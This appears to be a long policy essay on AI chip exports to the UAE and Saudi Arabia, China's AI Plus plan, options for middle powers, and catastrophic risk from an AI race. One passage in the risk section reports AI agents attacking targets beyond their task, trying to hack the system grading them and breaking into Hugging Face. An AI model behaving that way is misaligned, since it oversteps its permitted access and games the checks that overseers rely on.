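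The evidence since the summer is more mixed. Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Supply has therefore grown, although higher prices may account for part of the increase. Rents on some chips fell sharply in late November, while the price of the large clusters used for training kept rising. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* warned in November that a shortage of electricity could halt the AI boom by 2030, but such demand figures may include projects that nobody will build. Chips for the largest training runs are probably scarce now, and electricity could again become the tighter limit on computing as TSMC expands production. The exporter may therefore give up less by sending chips abroad later in a contract than at its start.

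### The Gulf deals of 2025

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. During the same trip, Humain announced plans for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

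The chips arrived slowly. The administration had just withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required a license for every sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. On November 19, the United States licensed exports to G42 and Humain (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, and Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000.

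Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes within the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to honor its investment pledges before it approved any sales, and other officials worried about the country's ties to China. Before the licenses came through, the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing raises a question about motives, but it does not show that the purchase influenced the decision.

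By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size. Even if both companies had received all 70,000 chips, American labs would have lost a modest 28,000, assuming they would otherwise have used 40% of the chips and had no access to them abroad. But that is 70% of the loss calculated for the UAE agreement, which covers seven times as many chips. The loss per chip is higher here because the foreign companies own all the chips.

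The available buildings also limit exports. According to Just Security, 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, so exporting 500,000 a year would require about 1.4 gigawatts of new capacity annually. G42's data center company has finished buildings for the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those buildings could hold about 70,000 chips. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips, with large-scale deployment to begin in mid-2027 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi*).

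### War damage and slower construction

Even before the war with Iran, the Gulf had only a small advantage in speed, which was supposed to be one of its strengths. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center then took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States, according to a model by two contributors to the Just Security article.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

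The model's wartime case adds six months to construction, 10% to building costs other than computer equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, or $50 million for a $10 billion data center. A UAE project would then take 28 months and probably earn less than an American one. These assumptions exclude the risk of losing the chips altogether.

Damage also raises the opportunity cost, because American labs cannot use servers that are offline. If war took the American firms' chips in the UAE offline 10% of the time, the share that labs could not use would rise from 20% to 28%, and the loss would rise from 40,000 chips to 56,000.

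Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report from September, says that work on the Abu Dhabi campus nevertheless continued after the companies took measures to protect their workers. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

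On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule, in effect since July 10, that moved the UAE into a favored export category with America's traditional allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires a license for advanced AI chips unless every recipient and user is on an approved list. Just Security wrote that the rule gave the UAE government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, which is roughly right for those two but not for the country as a whole.

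| Approved to receive AI chips without a license | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Covers their subsidiaries, with no expiry date |

To keep their approval, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or reapply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define this phrase. BIS could accept a new legal headquarters, or it could require American owners and managers, which would give Washington much more control.

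The rule says it will not compromise the construction of American digital infrastructure, but includes no way to ensure this. It sets no cap on the number of chips and does not require exporters to show that American buyers have enough, which they must show for H200 sales to China. During a shortage, Nvidia could fill a G42 order while an American lab waited.

Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners, and Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. The exporter may easily accept losing 2% of one lab's compute to supply one country, but not to supply each of ten. Congress could also tighten the terms. In November, lawmakers pushed to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill.

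### Theft, seizure and Chinese access

The opportunity-cost formula does not cover security. A host that controls a building can physically reach the servers that store a model's weights. Microsoft has considered isolating its chips and weights in a "vault within a vault" inside G42's facilities. This would make theft harder, but Microsoft still would not control the guards, the electricity or the outer locks.

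The UAE could seize a data center in a day, but it would have to do so openly, and it would then lose American software support, spare parts and future chips. With long timelines, that threat is probably enough to deter a seizure. If powerful AI were only months away, future chips would matter less, and the chips already in the data center would matter much more.

Chinese companies can rent exported chips remotely without stealing anything. Just Security warned that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, which were conditions of export licenses that G42 no longer needs. Rules on prohibited users still apply, however, and the November 2026 rule on remote access should restore some of the protection. The loss of inspection and reporting conditions may be more serious, since officials cannot enforce a ban if they do not know who is using the chips.

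In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, Egan (2025) recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while giving other partners less powerful systems. This limits what a thief or a hostile host could do, but the protection weakens with time. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A cluster with an eighth of the compute needed to train today's best model could therefore train an equal one in two years, after three halvings. The frontier would have advanced by then, but any danger from today's capability would remain.

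### Capital, energy, alliances and Huawei

Gulf governments offer money that American companies would otherwise have to raise themselves. Chavez estimates that the Stargate UAE data center could cost about $14.4 billion. G42 is funding it, and American firms expect to run the AI systems there. But Gulf investors can also finance data centers in the United States, and the UAE has already promised large investments there. This money counts as a benefit of chip exports only if it would not have come without them.

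The energy benefit of building abroad depends on whether a company can get power in the United States. If it can get power in Texas, building in the UAE instead saves two months at best and may now take longer. If it cannot get power anywhere in the country, even a slow and expensive foreign site adds compute. Egan suggests that Britain and Australia, which are both far from Iranian missiles, could help relieve American bottlenecks.

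Supporters also see the deals as diplomacy. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November licenses as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" approach. BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support against Iran. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitment in return for the rule, and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. The agreement may still strengthen the alliance in ways that aren't published, but such benefits are hard to check.

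The clearest success is G42's removal of Huawei equipment around the time of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, when G42 also sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies. American terms were much stricter then than they are now, so the United States may not have needed to offer so much. Huawei would also struggle to replace American suppliers soon, because China is short of chips for its own companies. Chavez warns that this could change quickly as China improves its chips and expands its cloud services abroad.

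### Selling chips, running data centers abroad or selling access from home

A country can supply foreign users with compute by selling them chips, by having its own companies run data centers abroad, or by keeping the chips at home and selling access over the internet. Suppose that domestic labs would otherwise have used 40% of a batch of 100,000 chips, and that foreign customers take half the capacity of any data center an American company runs for them, at home or abroad.

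| Form of export | Chips lost to domestic labs | How soon the labs could get them back |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the chips | 100,000 × 0.4 × 1 = 40,000 | Probably never |
| US-owned data center abroad | 100,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20,000 | When contracts allow, if the host cooperates |
| Access from home | 20,000 while foreign customers use half the capacity | When contracts allow, without needing a foreign government |

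The formula would give a loss of zero when foreign customers remotely use chips in the exporter's country, because no chip is exported, but those chips are still unavailable for research.

If timelines are short, selling foreign customers access to chips at home is the best of the three options. The exporter earns money now, keeps the model weights under its own guard and can move chips to research if a takeoff begins. Its drawback is that every foreign customer adds to the load on the domestic grid. An American-owned data center in a finished building abroad is next best, especially in a close ally. Selling chips outright is the worst option, because the exporter gives up the hardware just as each chip-month becomes most valuable.

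If timelines are long, American-owned data centers abroad are probably the best choice. They use foreign land and power, can satisfy laws that keep data in the country, and tie customers to cloud services that are expensive to leave. Chip sales also become more attractive, because new factories can replace the exported chips and the buyer bears the risk that the hardware loses its value. But a buyer can run Chinese models on American chips and buy its next generation of chips from another supplier.

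Access from home may be harder to sell over a long period. Foreign customers have already seen Washington's order against Anthropic lead to the loss of two leading models for 18 days. This form is the riskiest for them because it gives the exporter the control that makes it safest for the exporter. A US-owned data center on their own soil reduces that worry only a little, because the American operator can still close the account. Buyers who care most about independence will want to own the chips, even if they pay more or get older ones.

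## The choice facing China and countries without frontier labs

How much the United States gains by hurrying depends partly on whether China is hurrying too. China's labs are close to the frontier, so it could prioritize either leading there or spreading AI worldwide. Most other countries have no such labs, so they mainly choose whose AI to depend on and how much of it to run themselves.

### The AI Plus plan

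China's main plan for AI is AI Plus (also written AI+), which is meant to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released the plan on August 26, 2025.

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90% uptake, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
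| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

China's official 90% target covers only devices and agents, and the devices include phones, cars and home appliances. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal more broadly, as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. The official text also doesn't specify whether the 90% refers to people, firms or products. China could get close to the target by selling AI phones to people who rarely use the AI.

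Most of the plan concerns uses such as farm machinery, tutoring and elder care. But it also calls for new model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Like the American Action Plan, it pursues both adoption and frontier development, though it sets numerical targets only for adoption.

### Evidence that China also pursues the frontier

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) adds that Beijing wants cheap, open-weight models partly because other countries will use them.

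The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China's leaders see adoption and frontier research as supporting each other. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Beijing's city government has backed an institute for AGI since 2020, and the head of Alibaba calls superintelligence the ultimate goal. These examples are good evidence of ambition, but Jamestown reads too much into the AI Plus text when it counts targets for agents and devices as targets for AGI.

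The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which adds to the confusion. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks readers could safely assume the broader meaning in 2017 but no longer can. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways" toward AGI and lists general-purpose models separately. This is still a modest commitment, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organized its policy around it.

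Official publications have since used stronger language. In August, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wrote in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily* that AGI was the commanding height of future industry and urged national support for frontier work. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think the warning reflected only the journal's own view.

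Some Chinese laboratories are also automating their research without describing it as a step toward AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new network designs in two days. Qian therefore advises analysts to track what laboratories can do rather than how often they mention AGI.

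Many Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how AGI will come about. They expect it to need robots that act in the physical world and learn from the results. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou find leading state-funded institutes exploring this approach. This feedback loop would probably be slower than one that runs only in software, because someone has to build and repair the robots.

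The evidence suggests that the central government leans toward adoption while several laboratories aim for the frontier. It does not show which aim Beijing would choose if it had to give one up, or how soon Beijing expects powerful AI.

### Why scarce chips hide China's forecasts

A country that expects a slow takeoff has good reason to build efficient models, publish their weights and promote their use. So does a country that expects a fast takeoff but lacks the chips to win a race. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, attributes China's focus on open models and rapid deployment partly to American chip controls.

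The earlier payoff table can show how large this effect might be. Adoption-first was better by 4 in the gradual future, and frontier-first was better by 30 in the fast one. Suppose China's shortage of chips gives it only a 10% chance of winning a race, and that losing is worth no more than not racing. The expected advantage of racing in the fast future falls from 30 to 3, and the break-even probability of that future rises from 12% to 4/7, or about 57%. A Chinese leader who saw a 40% chance of a fast future would choose adoption, while an American leader with the same forecast would race.

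If more chips raised China's chance of winning to 50%, the break-even probability would fall to 4/19, or about 21%. The same leader would then start racing, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. So selling chips to China could give it a reason to race as well as the means.

Stated beliefs do not fully solve the problem either. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers may favor theories of AGI in which compute matters less, partly because they have so little of it. The theory American laboratories prefer suits their position just as well, since they have plenty of chips and fewer factories.

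China's response when chips become available is better evidence of how soon it expects a takeoff. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected a decisive takeoff within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get. The limits suggest Beijing thought its chipmakers had time to improve, but it may also have feared Washington would cut off supply again once Chinese laboratories depended on imported chips.

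China also has reasons to promote adoption that have little to do with takeoff. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and VandeHei puts youth unemployment at 19%. Robots that replace missing workers would be useful on any timeline, though AI that replaced young office workers could raise unemployment.

### A rival that starts racing late

If China is not racing, the United States can move more slowly. The equation for the gap between a leader and a follower gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose again that the leader advances by 1 unit a month and that copying closes 5% of the gap each month. If China's own research adds 0.8 units a month when it races, the gap settles at 4 units. If it adds 0.5 when China is not racing, the gap settles at 10. The United States could then slow to 0.7 units a month and still keep a lead of 4. It could use the extra time for safety work or use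 the freed chips to serve customers.

If China chose to race after an American breakthrough, that would restore part of the case for speed, but only gradually. A gap of 10 units when China sped up to 0.8 would still be about 7.3 units after a year and 5.8 after two. If China also doubled its copying rate through distillation or theft, the gap would be about 4.4 units after a year. An American leader that had slowed to 0.7 would have to speed up again, because China would be advancing faster even without copying.

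VandeHei reports that BloombergNEF expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. In a late race, chips would therefore limit China more than electricity would. China might put much of its effort into robotics, and American observers might not recognize this as a race to AGI.

A late start could be dangerous as well as slow. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, has warned that the later a country becomes convinced of AGI, the worse the consequences it faces. A latecomer would be especially tempted by theft and sabotage, because neither requires years of chip production.

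### Options for countries without a frontier lab

The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI compute. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) uses the term *middle powers* for countries such as France, India and Britain, which have money and capable governments but cannot build frontier AI alone. They can stockpile oil or weapons for an emergency, but not access to a closed model, because every request goes to a computer that someone else controls.

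| Option | Forecast that favors it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the best access | The newest models stay much better than the alternatives, and suppliers keep selling them | The supplier's government withdraws access |
| Build on open-weight models | Followers catch up quickly, and older capability is good enough | Developers stop publishing their best models |
| Own some compute | AI becomes essential to public services | The chips are imported and soon become outdated |
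| Join an alliance | The frontier pulls ahead and governments reserve it for trusted partners | The stronger ally makes new demands |
| Stay neutral | AI improves gradually and markets stay open | The world splits into blocs and both exclude the neutral country |

Several of these options work together, since an open-weight model is a useful backup only if the country has chips to run it. Alliance and neutrality are harder to combine. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to limit its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

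Leicht's AI Frontiers article explains how the United States and China affect this choice. If both restrict their models for military reasons, a middle power needs a patron, and must be useful to that patron and able to guard its secrets. If both sell AI much as countries sell oil, a middle power mainly needs money and can buy from either. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its models while China gives slightly weaker ones away. A country could then save money by using Chinese models for years, but lose access to American ones just when they became essential.

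Late 2026 has elements of all three situations, because Washington promotes AI exports but has also shown that it can stop them. Neither courting both powers nor aligning closely with the United States has provided secure access. Malaysia, Winter-Levy and Leicht's example of a country that courts both powers, now faces American license requirements for advanced chips. Britain chose close alignment, but Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with it over food safety standards.

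### What *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, examine this dependence after the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. They see three differences between the withdrawal and an ordinary supplier's failure. The order took effect faster than any customer could find a replacement, and Washington could restore access selectively, starting with partners it trusted. A country could also lose the best models for its own defense while attackers kept using open-weight ones. They consider this last risk mainly a future one, because most successful attacks still exploit basic security failings.

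They compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe, despite decades of alliance, to build its own system, Galileo. But once Europe had launched the satellites, it could use them for many years. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying to replace it.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries seek control over running AI instead of trying to lead in training it. They estimate that a country could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language might cost less than $10 million. Competing at the frontier would take billions, and the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

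Local data centers make a country only partly independent. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Open-weight models also carry a political risk, since reports in July 2026 suggested that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Governments should therefore keep copies of the weights and regularly practice switching to those copies.

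They also advise organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producing country. This would be sensible if AI remained an ordinary product, but a country could lose its place in an American alliance as a result. A Chinese open-weight model run on local computers might be an acceptable compromise, because no Chinese company would operate it.

The June order may have been an aberration, and the paper acknowledges that it generalizes from a single case. An interruption of less than three weeks is weak evidence that Washington would cut off an ally for a year. That evidence justifies an inexpensive backup, but not a national attempt to match OpenAI.

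### The European Union's 2026 plans

The European Union (EU) is large enough to try several options at once. By mid-2026 it aimed to raise €200 billion through its InvestAI program and support four or five "gigafactories", large computing centers with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described a plan for seven at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). She put the cost of Europe's wider technological independence at €500 billion or more.

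If each center still has 100,000 chips, the seven will have 700,000. That is about 39% of the 1.8 million chips that OpenAI alone has by one estimate, although the types of chip may differ. A single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. The EU also has to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

The same centers look much more useful for running models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. With 64 chips per copy, one gigafactory could run about 1,500 copies and all seven almost 11,000, each serving many users. If open-weight models stay a few months behind the frontier, these copies could support much of Europe's government and industry even if American companies withdrew.

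The EU's best choice therefore depends heavily on the forecast:

- **Gradual progress and commodity models.** The gigafactories should mostly run models for European users, and training and advice for firms may matter more than additional chips. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can even lead at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.
- **Fast progress that rivals soon copy.** Europe can wait for open-weight versions, but it needs enough chips to run them as soon as they appear.
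- **Fast progress that is hard to copy.** Europe needs reliable access to American models, and something valuable to offer in return.

The most valuable thing Europe has to offer is probably ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Winter-Levy and Leicht think ASML gives Europe lasting influence because chipmakers also need the company's continuing help. But withholding new machines might take about five years to affect the other side's AI, whereas Washington can withdraw a model within hours. Stopping maintenance would work sooner but would also threaten the supply of chips for Europe's own data centers.

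A more ambitious proposal would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). All countries other than the United States and China together have less than that today, if the two figures measure the same kind of capacity. Europe would have to build much faster than the rest of the world while the United States and China are also expanding.

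### Losing access during a fast takeoff

None of these options fully solves the problem of access to the best models in a fast takeoff. The leading country would have the strongest reasons to keep those models for itself just when other countries needed them most. It might want the compute for research, fear theft or want to keep a military advantage. A laboratory could also stop releasing its newest models, and a contract for access to its public ones would then be of little help.

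A backup protects a country least when a takeoff makes the best foreign model much more valuable and access to it less secure. Suppose the best foreign model is worth 100 to a country each year, an open-weight backup is worth 60, and there is a 20% chance of losing access for the whole year. The expected loss is 20 without the backup and 8 with it. If a takeoff raises the value of the best model to 300 while the backup stays at 60, the expected loss is 48 even with the backup. If the chance of losing access also rises to 50%, the expected loss is 120.

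Building a frontier model domestically would probably take too long. If Europe began a gigafactory in December 2026 and finished it in two years, about the usual time for a large American data center, it would open around the end of 2028. Training could take another 6 to 18 months, so the model would be ready between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Europe would also need researchers with frontier experience, most of whom work elsewhere.

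A country that expects a fast takeoff therefore has to negotiate before the takeoff begins. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend seeking published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such promises would help in a dispute like the one in June, but a government that believed its lead was about to become decisive might break them. The promises would be more credible if the supplier also depended on the customer for something it could not quickly replace.

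## Catastrophic risk under each strategy

The payoff table treats a fast takeoff as a prize for whichever country leads it. It could also end in a disaster for every country, including the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad in some other way. AI could cause such an event through:

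- **Loss of control.** AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer stop them.
- **Misuse.** Someone uses AI to do enormous harm, for example by making a biological weapon.
- **War between states.** A country attacks to stop a rival's AI program, or AI makes a crisis harder to contain.
- **Extreme concentration of power.** A government, company or small group uses AI to dominate everyone else.

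Each strategy can raise or lower each of these risks.

| Risk | Frontier-first | Adoption-first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Leaves less time for safety work, but a secure lead could buy some back | Eases the pressure to race, but can make society dependent on AI it cannot switch off |
| Misuse | Keeps the best models in few hands, but leaves most defenders without them | Gives more people dangerous capabilities, but gives defenders more practice |
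| War | Gives a rival that fears domination a reason to attack | Reduces that fear, but gives more countries capable AI |
| Concentration of power | Increases it if the lead becomes decisive | Reduces it between countries, though a few suppliers may gain power over many customers |

Most technical safety research is about *alignment*, which means making AI act as its developers and users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that alignment mainly prevents loss of control. A perfectly aligned system could still help a dictator, and a rival might start a war before the system was finished.

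Loss of control became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

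### How racing cuts the time for safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the developer's *safety range*, the levels of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research extends this range, while capability research moves the developer closer to its limit. Tests can indicate that the next model will exceed the range, but this warning is useful only if the developer can stop, which it may be unable to do in a close race.

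Racing also leaves less time to study each model. Suppose safety researchers need nine months with a model to learn how to supervise it reliably. If a more capable generation arrives every 12 months, they finish three months early. But if racing doubles the pace, the next generation arrives after six months, when a third of the work remains. Legislation and treaties are even harder to speed up than safety research.

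Defenders of racing reply that safety research needs frontier models, because results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones and stronger models can do some of the research themselves. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks that doing safety research during a slowdown in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considers today's models good enough to learn from, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Safety research was therefore a good reason to build today's models, but it is a weaker reason to replace them as fast as possible.

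### Spending a lead on caution

A better reply is that a country with a secure lead has time to slow down. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In its main example, a full-speed takeoff, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes 18 months. If the leader and a rival six months behind both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves the compute from capability research to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. The pause can last longer than the six-month lead because most of the rival's progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes.

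If the leader instead gave all its compute to customers during the pause, the chance would fall only to 71%. So switching chips from frontier research to adoption does little for safety in this model, because most of the benefit comes from the safety research.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If the rival's takeoff instead continues to the end, the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

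The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no lab can do so alone without falling behind. An American lab that is six months ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor cannot safely pause for months unless that competitor does too. Using a national lead to slow down therefore probably requires domestic regulation.

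Rivalry makes that regulation harder to pass. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that any lead gained this way disappears within months, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages understate the gap, but lags of four to eight months are still short compared with the time needed to rebuild a regulator.

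### War and domination

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a race to be extremely dangerous, since a rival that fears a decisive disadvantage may attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this concern to Taiwan, where a race would make a crisis more likely to become a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Drones could disable command systems without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. A country might put its nuclear forces on higher alert if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles. AI could also shorten the time for decisions so much that leaders could no longer use a hotline to calm a crisis, although reliable AI advice might prevent some mistakes. A race would make these dangers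 worse by raising tensions and leaving less time to negotiate.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race could undermine the liberal democracy that many people want to protect by winning it. If AI systems gave a government overwhelming power over foreign rivals, that government or the company that built the systems could also use them against the country's own citizens.

One proposed alternative is for states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, visible data centers unnecessary. If data centers became too secure for covert sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left, and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war.

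### Whether racing serves a country's own interests

The case for racing usually rests on four assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum initially accept: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and another country is racing or will race. They illustrate the resulting choice with hypothetical payoffs.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
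|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in its supporters' view | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes | 3 | 1 |

In the supporters' view, the two countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer the outcome where neither races (3 each) to the one where both do (2 each). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a small lead may not be decisive and a rival could erase it through theft or sabotage.

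Even with the revised numbers, holding back is the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race, because racing is equally good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. For example, if the rival were 90% likely to race when the country raced, racing would be worth 1.2 on average (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9). Holding back would be worth more only if it cut the rival's probability of racing below 60%.

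Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have a substantial effect, because racing helps convince a rival that it has to race too. They also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between countries. The evidence on China still mostly supports that second claim, although some Chinese laboratories are aiming for AGI.

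The best argument for racing is that a rival might race regardless. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and a country that held back would also risk foreign domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. But they argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a government can use agreements, inspections and sanctions to change its rival's choice.

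### When the possible loss outweighs the prize

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a self-interested country prefers to pause. In its model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control of it. A safe victory is worth 1, and both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe.

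If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when *C* is at least:

(*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage (1 means the winner takes everything), *L* is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing improves its chances. The threshold is about 1.6 when *W* is 1, *B* is 1.5 and the countries are evenly matched (*L* is 0.5). If the rival races, the threshold is (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1, or about 8.9 with the same values. The table applies the formulas to other cases.

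| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes everything | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing improves the chances half as much (*B* = 0.75) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| That leader's rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal countries would each pause if they trusted the other to pause, and race if they didn't. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma* and think it describes the real situation better than a prisoner's dilemma. Diplomacy can help more in a trust dilemma, because neither country wants to break a pause it expects the other to keep.

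The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing gave the same advantage with a 1% risk, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. The model also makes pausing unusually attractive, because a country that pauses takes no risk and can still build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

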